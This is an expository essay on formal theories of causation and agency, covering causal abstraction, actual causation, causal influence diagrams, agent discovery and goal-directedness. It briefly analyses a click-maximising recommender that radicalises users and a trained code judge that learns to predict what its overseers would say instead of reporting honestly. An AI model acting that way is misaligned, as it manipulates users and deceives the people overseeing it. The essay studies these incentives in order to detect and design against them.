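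This is good evidence for causal abstraction as a test of a given explanation. But Méloux and colleagues wrote the map for each system by hand, so their benchmark doesn't test what happens when a computer searches very flexible maps for one that scores well. They also note that interchange intervention accuracy is measured only on outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the steps in between match.

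Lorenz and Tull (2026) look for a better general definition in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes fit together, to show that many existing definitions are special cases of one equation, which makes the definitions easier to compare. They also propose a stricter relation, in which the models must agree about the effects of interventions and each mechanism in the coarse model must match particular mechanisms in the detailed one. But they say there is no consensus on which definition suits which situation, and their general equation doesn't limit the complexity of the map either.

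A more ambitious aim is to learn the coarse model from detailed data. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) show how to do this if the detailed variables influence one another only through a few hidden factors. To identify the factors, they assume that each factor has some detailed variables that influence only that factor and others that only that factor influences. This may be reasonable for genes that work in groups, but it is an assumption about the system that doesn't follow from the definition of abstraction.

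Even when some coarse variables are already fixed, there can be more than one good way to choose the rest. In *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026) suppose that an expert has defined the treatment and the outcome, and ask which other coarse variables would remove the confounding between them. In one small example, adding one variable is enough. Another solution adds three, and dropping any one of the three brings the confounding back. Massidda and colleagues need a further condition on the strengths of the effects to ensure that at most one solution qualifies.

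Researchers may also want to combine models that describe different parts of a system at different levels of detail. In Schooltink and Zennaro's *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, one model of a forest treats deer as a single population and another separates red deer from fallow deer. Mapping both into parts of a coarser model lets an ecologist use them together, but the ecologist first has to decide that the difference between the species doesn't matter for the question being studied.

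### The modeller's choices

Whether a map between two models is an abstraction has a definite mathematical answer once the list of interventions is fixed. The modeller chooses that list, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose every diet a clinic offers raises LDL and HDL by equal amounts. Raising total cholesterol by 10 then always adds 5 units of each and raises the risk score by 2 × 5 − 5 = 5, so the clinic can safely treat total cholesterol as a cause. If the clinic starts prescribing a drug that raises only HDL, raising the total by 10 no longer has a single effect on the risk score.

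The modeller also has to decide how complicated a map to allow and how much error to accept. These decisions depend partly on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour might accept a complicated map if it keeps working on new inputs, whereas someone who wants to understand the network learns little if the map itself performs the computation they are trying to explain. Similar choices arise when we treat a group of agents as one agent. A modeller who can adjust the map and the list of interventions after seeing the results can bias the test towards a favourite explanation. Choosing both in advance, as the RCT-DUPLICATE researchers did with their analysis plans, would make a pass more convincing.

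## Actual causation: which event caused which

People can agree about a system's variables, its equations and everything that happened, and still disagree about which event caused the outcome. A court may want to know whether one company's waste killed the fish in a river, which is a different question from whether such waste tends to kill fish. Philosophers call this relation between particular events actual causation. Many now define it with structural causal models, but after about 25 years of this work they have not agreed on a definition.

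### Two rocks and one bottle

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test works in most everyday cases but fails in a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken anyway. By this test, Suzy's throw was not a cause, though almost everyone would say it was.

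The simplest model has one equation, in which the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. This treats the two children alike, so no definition could use it to tell them apart. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore added a variable for each hit. Every variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and not (Suzy hits)

Shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

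"Billy hits" means that Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. Both children throw, so "Suzy hits" is 1, "Billy hits" is 0, and the bottle shatters.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Judging by citations, theirs has been the most influential approach, according to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025). Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions (X can be one variable or several):

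1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and set X to a different value, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, that condition is the but-for test. The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

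To apply the definition to Suzy, we hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of 0 and set her throw to 0. Neither rock hits, so the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because if we set it to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits and shatters the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

### The counterexamples behind the revisions

The 2001 definition let us give the other variables values they did not have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we could suppose that Billy had not thrown. To keep such suppositions from making Billy's throw a cause too, Halpern and Pearl required that, when we make the supposed change and keep the candidate cause, the outcome still happens no matter which of the remaining variables we restore to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because, if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw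 and restore "Billy hits" to its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't break even though Billy throws.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that this condition didn't handle. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires another gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. By the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun was a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to still happen when we keep the candidate cause and make only some of those hypothetical changes. If A loads the gun and we stop C but leave B alone, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

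Other counterexamples followed. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison somebody's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. By the 2005 definition, the antidote caused the person to survive, because it would have made the difference if the coffee had been poisoned.

In a stranger example, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's two voters are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if the ballot also has a candidate C who gets no votes. Eight of A's voters could then have chosen C, making the result 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied.

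The 2015 definition avoids both results because it never changes the other variables from their actual values. Its drawback is how it treats two events that are each enough for the outcome. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Each was a cause in the earlier versions, but in the 2015 version only the two together are a cause, and the match is merely "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. But this brings back the problem with the antidote, which is also part of a cause, because it and the assassin's restraint together form a cause of the victim's survival.

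### The match and the antidote

The two stories have the same equation:

Fire = Lightning or Match

Survival = No poison or Antidote

In both stories, both variables on the right-hand side of the equation are true. A definition that uses only the equations and what happened must therefore treat the match and the antidote the same way. Yet most people would call the match a cause of the fire and would not call the antidote a cause of survival.

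One solution is to add detail, as with the rocks. If the model includes a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, that variable's actual value is 0, and the antidote is no longer a cause or part of one. This seems reasonable because the added variable represents a real chemical reaction. But a modeller can also add a variable to the fire story for whether the match starts the fire without lightning, and then the match is not a cause either. Halpern considers this an advantage, since the choice of variables reflects what the modeller cares about. It also means that two lawyers could get opposite verdicts from accurate models of the same fire.

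Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, instead rank possible situations by how normal they are. We may use an imagined situation to show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as what happened. For the match, we imagine no match and no lightning, which is more normal than having both. For the antidote, we imagine poison and no antidote. Poisoning is less normal than the assassin not poisoning, but leaving out the antidote is more normal than the bodyguard adding it. Halpern and Hitchcock treat this situation and the actual one as impossible to rank against each other, so we can't use it to show that the antidote is a cause, and the antidote doesn't count as one.

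Their ranking also explains why people attribute a fire to a match and not to the oxygen in the air. If the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might well attribute it to the oxygen.

### Who caused the shortage of pens?

Experiments show that norms affect these judgements. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser asked people about a case in which administrative assistants may take pens from a receptionist's desk but professors may not. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People rated whether each had caused the problem, from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Yet both were causes by the but-for test, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

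Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got averages of 4.05 for the professor, which is almost neutral, and 2.51 for the assistant. The gap was less than half as large as in the original experiment. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the averages were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. The assistant did the same thing in both stories but got a higher rating when the professor broke no rule.

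Many philosophers would object that norms affect only how people talk about causes, and that whether one event caused another cannot depend on a department's rules about pens. David Lewis called the habit of singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and dismissed it. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective, but that actual causation is a more specialized notion which people use to assign responsibility afterwards, and they think norms belong in it.

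That reply is fair where blame is the issue, but it leaves us a lot of freedom in choosing the ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who doesn't water some flowers, which then die in hot weather. Philosophers variously hold that such omissions are never causes, are always causes, are causes of a secondary kind, or are causes only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four views by adjusting the ranking. This helps explain the disagreement, but a theory that fits all four views can't help us choose between them. The ranking also can't rely on a rule such as "don't cause problems", because we would need to know who caused the problem before we could tell who broke the rule.

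### A definition that starts from usefulness

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) tries to define actual causation without relying on intuitions about stories. Beckers bases the definition on the view that claims about actual causes are useful because they help people learn and communicate a causal model. Under this definition, X is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on X in some simplified version of the model.

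We simplify a model by removing arrows and replacing the missing influence with chance. Each removal must completely end one variable's influence on another. It must preserve every dependence that held in the actual case and should create as few new ones as possible.

In the bottle story, we can remove the arrow from "Billy hits" to "Shatters". The bottle then shatters if Suzy hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without her throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause. We can't remove the arrow from "Suzy hits" to "Shatters" instead, because her hit would still influence the bottle by preventing Billy's hit.

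This gives a principled reason for ignoring Billy's rock. But Beckers's definition also uses only the model and what happened, so it can't distinguish the match from the antidote without more detail.

### When the equations leave something to chance

Halpern's definition assumes that the equations determine what would have happened. But our answer for the kidney patient who recovered after surgery on a small stone depended on which functions we chose. Pearl holds that one set of functions is the true one, even if nobody knows which.

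Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that sometimes no set of hidden variables can remove chance from a model, if every variable must stand for something real and its values must combine freely with those of the others. Suppose a dial has three positions, which turn a lamp red, green or blue, and that the positions have no finer detail. If a model records only whether the dial is at red, then whenever it isn't, the lamp may be green or blue. To remove this chance, we would have to add a hidden variable with at least two values. Each value would also have to be possible when the dial is at red, which would split that single position into two.

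We could record all three positions. Beckers answers that nobody has a general rule for telling when a set of variables is detailed enough. The argument also assumes that a most detailed level of description exists, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Beckers treats the outcomes under different treatments as independent where chance remains. If the kidney model included every cause of success except pure chance, a patient's recovery after surgery would give no information about whether the keyhole method would have worked. The chance that it would have failed would then be 13%, its ordinary failure rate for small stones. This approach is a compromise between Pearl and Philip Dawid. Dawid rejects both hidden determinism and counterfactuals about individuals, although he once suggested the same independence assumption.

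The 13% figure isn't reliable for real patients, because their general health probably affects both operations and isn't in the model. Beckers expects the method to be most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs, where they can list all the causes. If the argument is right, even the but-for test will sometimes give only a probability.

### One concept or several

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which applies actual causation to diagrams of how machines fail, still sets out all three Halpern–Pearl versions. Perhaps researchers haven't found the right definition yet. People largely agree about Suzy and Billy, and the 2015 version is simpler than its predecessors and handles the standard cases better.

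Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that there is no single concept to find. Fischer distinguishes three, each broader than the one before:

- A total cause passes the but-for test. To prevent the outcome, it is enough to prevent this cause.
- A path-changing cause passes the test if we hold some other things at their actual values. Suzy's throw is one. To save the bottle, we would have to stop her and also deal with Billy's rock.
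- A contributing cause may pass the test only if we change other things as well. The match is one, because to save the forest we would have to prevent both the match and the lightning.

An example from Halpern shows why the differences between definitions matter. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, stopping either company would have saved them. If it takes 50 kg, only stopping both would have. If it takes 80 kg, stopping A would have saved the fish, but stopping B would not. In that last case, B is still a cause by the 2005 definition if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kg.

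An agency that wants to protect the fish should concentrate on A. Halpern says a court would typically want to count B as a contributor too, and it would be odd for B's liability to depend on what other amounts A could have dumped. The agency and the court can agree on all the facts and still need different answers, which makes Fischer's reading more convincing.

But Fischer's list of three concepts must be incomplete. They too depend only on the equations and what happened, so they put the match and the antidote in the same class. Separating those seems to require another concept, involving norms or expectations. Park and colleagues note that some researchers have already given up looking for a single definition. If the word "cause" does cover several concepts, any single definition will keep facing counterexamples, because it will fit one use of the word and fail in cases where another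 use gives a different answer.

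## Causal models of agents and their incentives

A causal graph can show what would happen if somebody set a variable to a certain value, but not which value they would choose. A causal influence diagram represents that choice by marking some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used the causal version to predict how machine-learning systems behave when trained to pursue an objective.

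### A recommender and its users

One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a user on a website and gets a reward for each click. The user's original opinions influence the system's model of them, and the system observes only this model. The posts and the original opinions influence the user's later opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and these later opinions.

The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to change people's opinions to get more clicks. Some made-up click rates show how these aims can conflict:

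| | Calm posts | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| User with moderate opinions | 20% | 15% |
| User with extreme opinions | 10% | 40% |

Suppose half the users start out moderate and half extreme. A series of angry posts makes moderate users extreme, while calm posts don't change anyone's opinions. Users click on 15% of posts if the system shows everybody calm ones, but 40% if it shows everybody angry ones, because no moderate users are left. A system that maximizes clicks will therefore show angry posts even to the people who originally preferred calm ones.

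Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can gain utility by using its decision to influence a variable. To test for it, we keep the agent's best decision but give the variable the value it would have had under some other decision. The agent has the incentive if this changes the expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows. For a moderate user, the best decision is to show angry posts, which gives a click rate of 40%. If the user saw the angry posts but kept the opinions they would have had after calm ones, the rate would drop to 15%.

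The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision to the utility through the variable. Here the path is posts → later opinions → clicks.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead. A separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. The posts still influence the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer influence the reward, so the path is gone. In the example, the redesigned system shows calm posts to moderate users and angry posts to people who were already extreme, and the click rate falls from 40% to 30%.

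### What an agent would use

A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. In the redesigned system, the model of the user's opinions has this value. Without it, the system's best policy would be to show everybody angry posts, and the predicted click rate would be 27.5% instead of 30%.

To test for value of information, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision if there isn't one already. If the variable is then d-separated from the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it has no value of information. (The test doesn't apply to variables that the decision influences, because the agent can't observe those in time.)

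A response incentive exists on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. The agent doesn't have to observe the variable directly. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a computer to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary population, race affects which school people attend, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these.

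To test for a response incentive, we first delete any arrow into the decision from an observation that has no value of information, which removes the arrow from gender. We then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. Hiding the high school from the predictor would remove the incentive on race. A response incentive can also be desirable, for example if the variable is a shutdown button.

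### What the theorems cover

Everitt and colleagues proved that all three tests are sound and complete. If a graph fails a test, no model with that graph has the incentive (soundness). If it passes, at least one model with that graph does (completeness), so no other test could rule out more from the graph alone.

Passing a test therefore doesn't prove that a particular system has the incentive. The original recommender's graph passes the test for value of information on its model of the user, but at the click rates given above, that model has no value to the recommender, because angry posts get the most clicks from every user.

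The theorems cover agents that make a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy at once, as in a training process. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a thesis by one of the co-authors, extends some of the results to several decisions, but a complete test for value of information in general was still an open problem.

Some of these conclusions follow from the causal graph alone, without assuming that the system is rational. If no path runs from the posts through later opinions to the reward, the posts can't raise the reward by that route, whatever policy the system follows. The claim that the grade predictor will ignore gender needs more than the graph, because the theorem shows only that some optimal policy ignores gender. A badly trained predictor might use it anyway.

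The conclusions also depend on drawing the right graph. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out a problem with the redesigned recommender. Companies often train click predictors on past data. If moderate users in that data were shown a series of angry posts, became extreme and clicked on 40% of the posts, the predictor will estimate a 40% chance that a moderate user clicks on an angry post. The redesigned system will then show everybody angry posts again. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must exclude the effect of such changes of opinion, and suggested training it on how people respond to each post on its own, but their diagram is the same whether or not anyone follows this advice.

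### Moving the cheese

Kenton and colleagues wanted experiments that could show which diagram is right, including which variables are decisions. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

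0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

If it tries to go left, the probability is 30%. To run the test, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable, called its mechanism, which records how it depends on its direct causes. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing a direction. An experimenter then changes the mechanisms one at a time, giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

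1. Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The mouse switches to going left, so its rule responds to where the cheese is.
2. Make the mouse slip 75% of the time. It again switches to going left, so its rule also responds to the ice.
3. Give out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
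4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It stops responding to where the cheese is, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would achieve.

The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its utility.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. If somebody converts a heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a typical machine-learning system as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer adapts.

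They prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, the most important being that every agent makes the best possible choice after every intervention. Interventions and the definition of a causal graph are enough to find which mechanisms respond to which, but labeling one variable a decision and another its goal relies on rational choice. A mouse that loved cheese but was slow to learn would therefore fail the procedure's test for agency.

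In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) argues that causal beliefs should constrain what people value. For example, the value of taking a headache pill depends on whether you have a headache, but it shouldn't if you learn that the pill doesn't work. Vassend uses this idea in an algorithm for building influence diagrams. The constraint is a proposed standard for reasonable preferences, which adds to the assumption of rational choice.

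### Scoring the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their score measures how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

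The assumption has to allow for imperfect agents. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, and then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, and its average log-probability is

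0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

Doubling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't affect. The score is also lower for easier goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the best policy's score fell because more policies would have done well.

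Suppose the rock could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we model its size as a decision, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3, for the goal of blocking the pipe. Unlike the test by intervention, the score depends only on what a system does, not on what it would do if the pipe changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help separate real goals from accidental ones, but leave this to later work.

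They also warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy has the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. If the variables leave out what a system is really aiming at, its score may be misleadingly low.

### Is there a fact about goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to eat it tomorrow. We can always make a goal more specific, and they see no general way to tell which version the mouse has. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

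They also think the score gives strange results. If there is no cheese, for example, every strategy is equally good, so they say that every mouse is equally directed towards it. But the score in that case is zero, the same as for a mouse that tosses a coin, which seems right.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence that goals can't be read directly from weights, but it doesn't rule out finding them in other ways, such as by changing a network's internal state and observing how it behaves.

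The objection about specific goals is the strongest, and MacDermott and colleagues partly concede it when they describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. But interventions can settle some of these questions. An experimenter can swap the cheese for a different kind or delay the meal, and see whether the mouse still comes. Some distinctions will always remain untested, but that is also true of the causes of heart disease. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

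A separate difficulty is that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure a model's abilities on controlled tasks, work out the best it could do with those abilities, and compare that with its actual performance.

### What a capable agent must know

Other theorems start from an agent's success and derive what it must have learned. The best known is in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). In the barometer example, suppose a forecaster wins $7 for correctly betting on a storm and loses $3 for betting wrongly, so a bet is worthwhile if the chance of a storm is above 30%. The chance is 50% when the needle falls by itself and 6% when it doesn't, so the forecaster bets only when the needle is low. If we then announce that a coin toss will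 set the needle, the chance of a storm is 16% whatever the needle shows, and a good forecaster stops betting. If the needle caused storms, a good forecaster would go on betting when it was low. We can therefore learn from the bets which way the causal arrows run, and by varying the intervention gradually until the bets switch, we can work out the probabilities too.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works in almost every environment, given some assumptions:

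- The agent chooses an optimal policy after every change in a large class of interventions.
- We know its utility function, which stays the same.
- Its decision doesn't influence the other variables that its utility depends on, just as a bet doesn't change the weather.
- No single policy is best under all the changes.

We can then use the agent's policies to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, we can still recover them approximately.

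*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe and move between, and whose rules stay fixed. The agent must achieve goals that take several steps, with a limited rate of failure. Suppose we offer the mouse on the ice a choice of two goals, to slip at most k times in 100 moves or to slip more than k times. A competent mouse will switch from the second goal to the first when k is about 25, which reveals how often it slips. In general, we can work out from such choices how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the estimates get better as the goals get longer or the agent fails less often. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that can only pursue goals one step away.

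Both theorems assume that an agent behaves successfully and derive its knowledge from that success, so little follows from them about an agent that often fails. They also show only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that a separate part of the agent works as a model. Carey adds that real systems can't adapt to every possible change, and that what they know may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

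In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 theorem takes the agent's goal as given, and they use influence diagrams to show what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and their feedback is always right during training. The system could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineers would say. Both policies get the same reward until some code contains a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method based only on behaviour cannot guarantee the honest policy unless it favours some agents over others that are equally capable.

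### Few uses so far

Their proof uses influence diagrams in theory. Carey reports that only a handful of researchers have tried to use incentive concepts in practice. One group reduced how much a simulated recommender changed its users' preferences, and another adapted the idea of a control incentive to language models. Carey attributes the scarcity of such work to the methods' need for causal knowledge that designers seldom have. To stop a recommender from exploiting changes in opinion, designers have to know how it models those changes, or how people's opinions would develop without it.

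Carey also notes that the graphical tests check whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. The recommender's graph would be the same whether angry posts raised the click rate for moderate users from 20% to 20.1% or from 20% to 40%.

Measuring the strength of an incentive would require a comparison that nobody can observe. No user sees angry posts while holding the opinions they would have had after seeing only calm ones. The same difficulty arises in asking how kidney patients would do after the keyhole operation if they had the blood pressure they would have had after open surgery. Carey replies that the graphical tests avoid the problem because they don't require calculating these quantities. To measure the strength, researchers will have to assume that certain background factors are independent, or find definitions that are easier to test.

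### When a group is an agent

The tests for incentives can also mislead when a system has several parts. In a common design for learning from rewards, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. The single-agent test finds no incentive for either part to influence the state of the world, because no path from that part's decision to its own utility passes through the state in the way the test requires. The system as a whole still acts to get rewards.

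Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, resolve this with causal abstraction. They prove that a coarser model, with one agent that maximizes the reward, correctly predicts how the actor and critic together respond to interventions. That model contains both the path action → state → reward and the incentive. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the same coarse diagram without proving it valid.

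Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent if some valid abstraction of it contains a variable that responds rationally to a utility function. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that values every outcome equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, parts that never adapt to anything cannot form a non-trivial agent. Whether a group counts as an agent can also depend on the definition of rationality.

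They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted the median vote, the error was 89% smaller than from predicting no change. It was 95% smaller when citizens had to pay for the losses their votes imposed on others, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. A trained neural network translated the citizens' preferences into those of the countries, so the earlier worry about very flexible maps applies too, although this map at least didn't succeed with every voting rule.

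## What the cases share, and whether agency can be formalized the same way

Several theories of causation were exact but of little use, and the same could be true of a theory of agency, even one as exact as the theorems about incentives. The table shows how the main attempts to formalize causation, and causal influence diagrams, do on six tests. Many of the entries are matters of degree.

| | Separates things that older language merged? | Outside check on its answers? | Rules proved sufficient? | Agrees with a separate rival? | Used by people who didn't build it? | Limits stated? |
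|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | Yes, if linear | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes, after 40 years | Partly |
| Probability-raising | Partly | No | No | Yes | Rarely | Mostly by critics |
| Granger causality | No | For forecasts only | No | No | Yes, widely | Yes |
| Potential outcomes | Yes | Yes, for averages | For randomized trials | Mostly | Yes, widely | Mostly |
| Structural causal models | Yes | Yes, for interventions | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
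| Actual causation | Partly | No | No | No | Rarely | Partly |
| Causal influence diagrams | Yes | Rarely | For single decisions | No | Rarely | Yes |

Popularity and clearly stated limits don't distinguish the successful formalizations from the failed ones. Granger causality is popular and its limits are clearly stated, but under its definition a barometer can count as a cause of wind.

Agreement between theorists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a mistaken assumption. Reichenbach and Suppes separately arrived at essentially the same definition of causation, and both started from the idea that a cause makes its effect more probable overall. Because of that idea, both versions wrongly imply that open surgery for kidney stones is not a cause of success.

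The outside check seems to matter most. Researchers largely agree about average effects, which they can check against randomized experiments, but still argue about actual causation, where they can only check a definition against people's judgements. Even people who all use potential outcomes agree about a drug's average effect but not about what we can say of one patient under two treatments. The questions experiments can answer may just be easier, though. The check also has to test the right thing, which is why accurate forecasts couldn't show that Granger's definition captured causation.

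Proofs of completeness don't guarantee that a formalism will succeed either. Structural causal models and causal influence diagrams both have them, but only a handful of researchers have used the incentive tests for causal influence diagrams in practice.

### More like momentum or more like fitness?

Physicists define an object's momentum as its mass times its velocity and can prove things about it. Biologists have no such formula for an organism's fitness, roughly its expected number of descendants, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body and its surroundings. For instance, thick fur that helps an animal in a cold climate harms it in a hot one.

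In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this contrast to describe a disagreement about AI safety. *Something like realism about rationality*, a short guide to the debate, says that people disagree about what the disagreement is. It credits Ngo with the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. Someone who holds this view would expect a fairly simple mathematical theory to describe intelligent agents in general, including ones nobody has built yet. Ngo was sceptical, partly because intelligence is so messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

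But biologists do have exact theories that involve fitness. Suppose half of a population of rabbits have thick fur and leave three offspring each, the other half have thin fur and leave one each, and the young inherit their parents' fur. Thick fur then goes from 50% of the population to 75% in one generation. A general equation covers all changes of this kind, but biologists have to count the offspring to apply it.

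Causation also seems to combine exact general rules with messy facts about particular systems. The truncated factorization works for any causal graph, but nobody can use it to find out whether stone size influences a surgeon's choice of operation. A theory of agency could do the same, and causal influence diagrams already do. Their tests for incentives are theorems, but designers still have to find out how posts change people's opinions.

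Another worry is that engineers can't build much on an imprecise theory. If each step of an argument has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that ten steps are all correct is about 35%. Causal theory partly avoids this problem because each step in the do-calculus is exact if the graph is correct.

Ngo later explained that the main question was how much we can learn about the AI systems people are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. Fitness makes sense as a concept, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be, and perfect rationality might be equally unclear. One reply was that some of the mathematical work is about agents with limited computing power.

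Idealization did little harm in the theory of causation. The completeness proofs assume exact probabilities, but statisticians know how the error shrinks as a study adds patients. No comparable result extends the theorems about capable agents to agents that often fail, so Ngo's worry applies more to agency than it did to causation. However, Ngo has since adopted a view close to the one the 2018 essay criticized.

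### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, calls the progress it hopes to make "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defines this, roughly, as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

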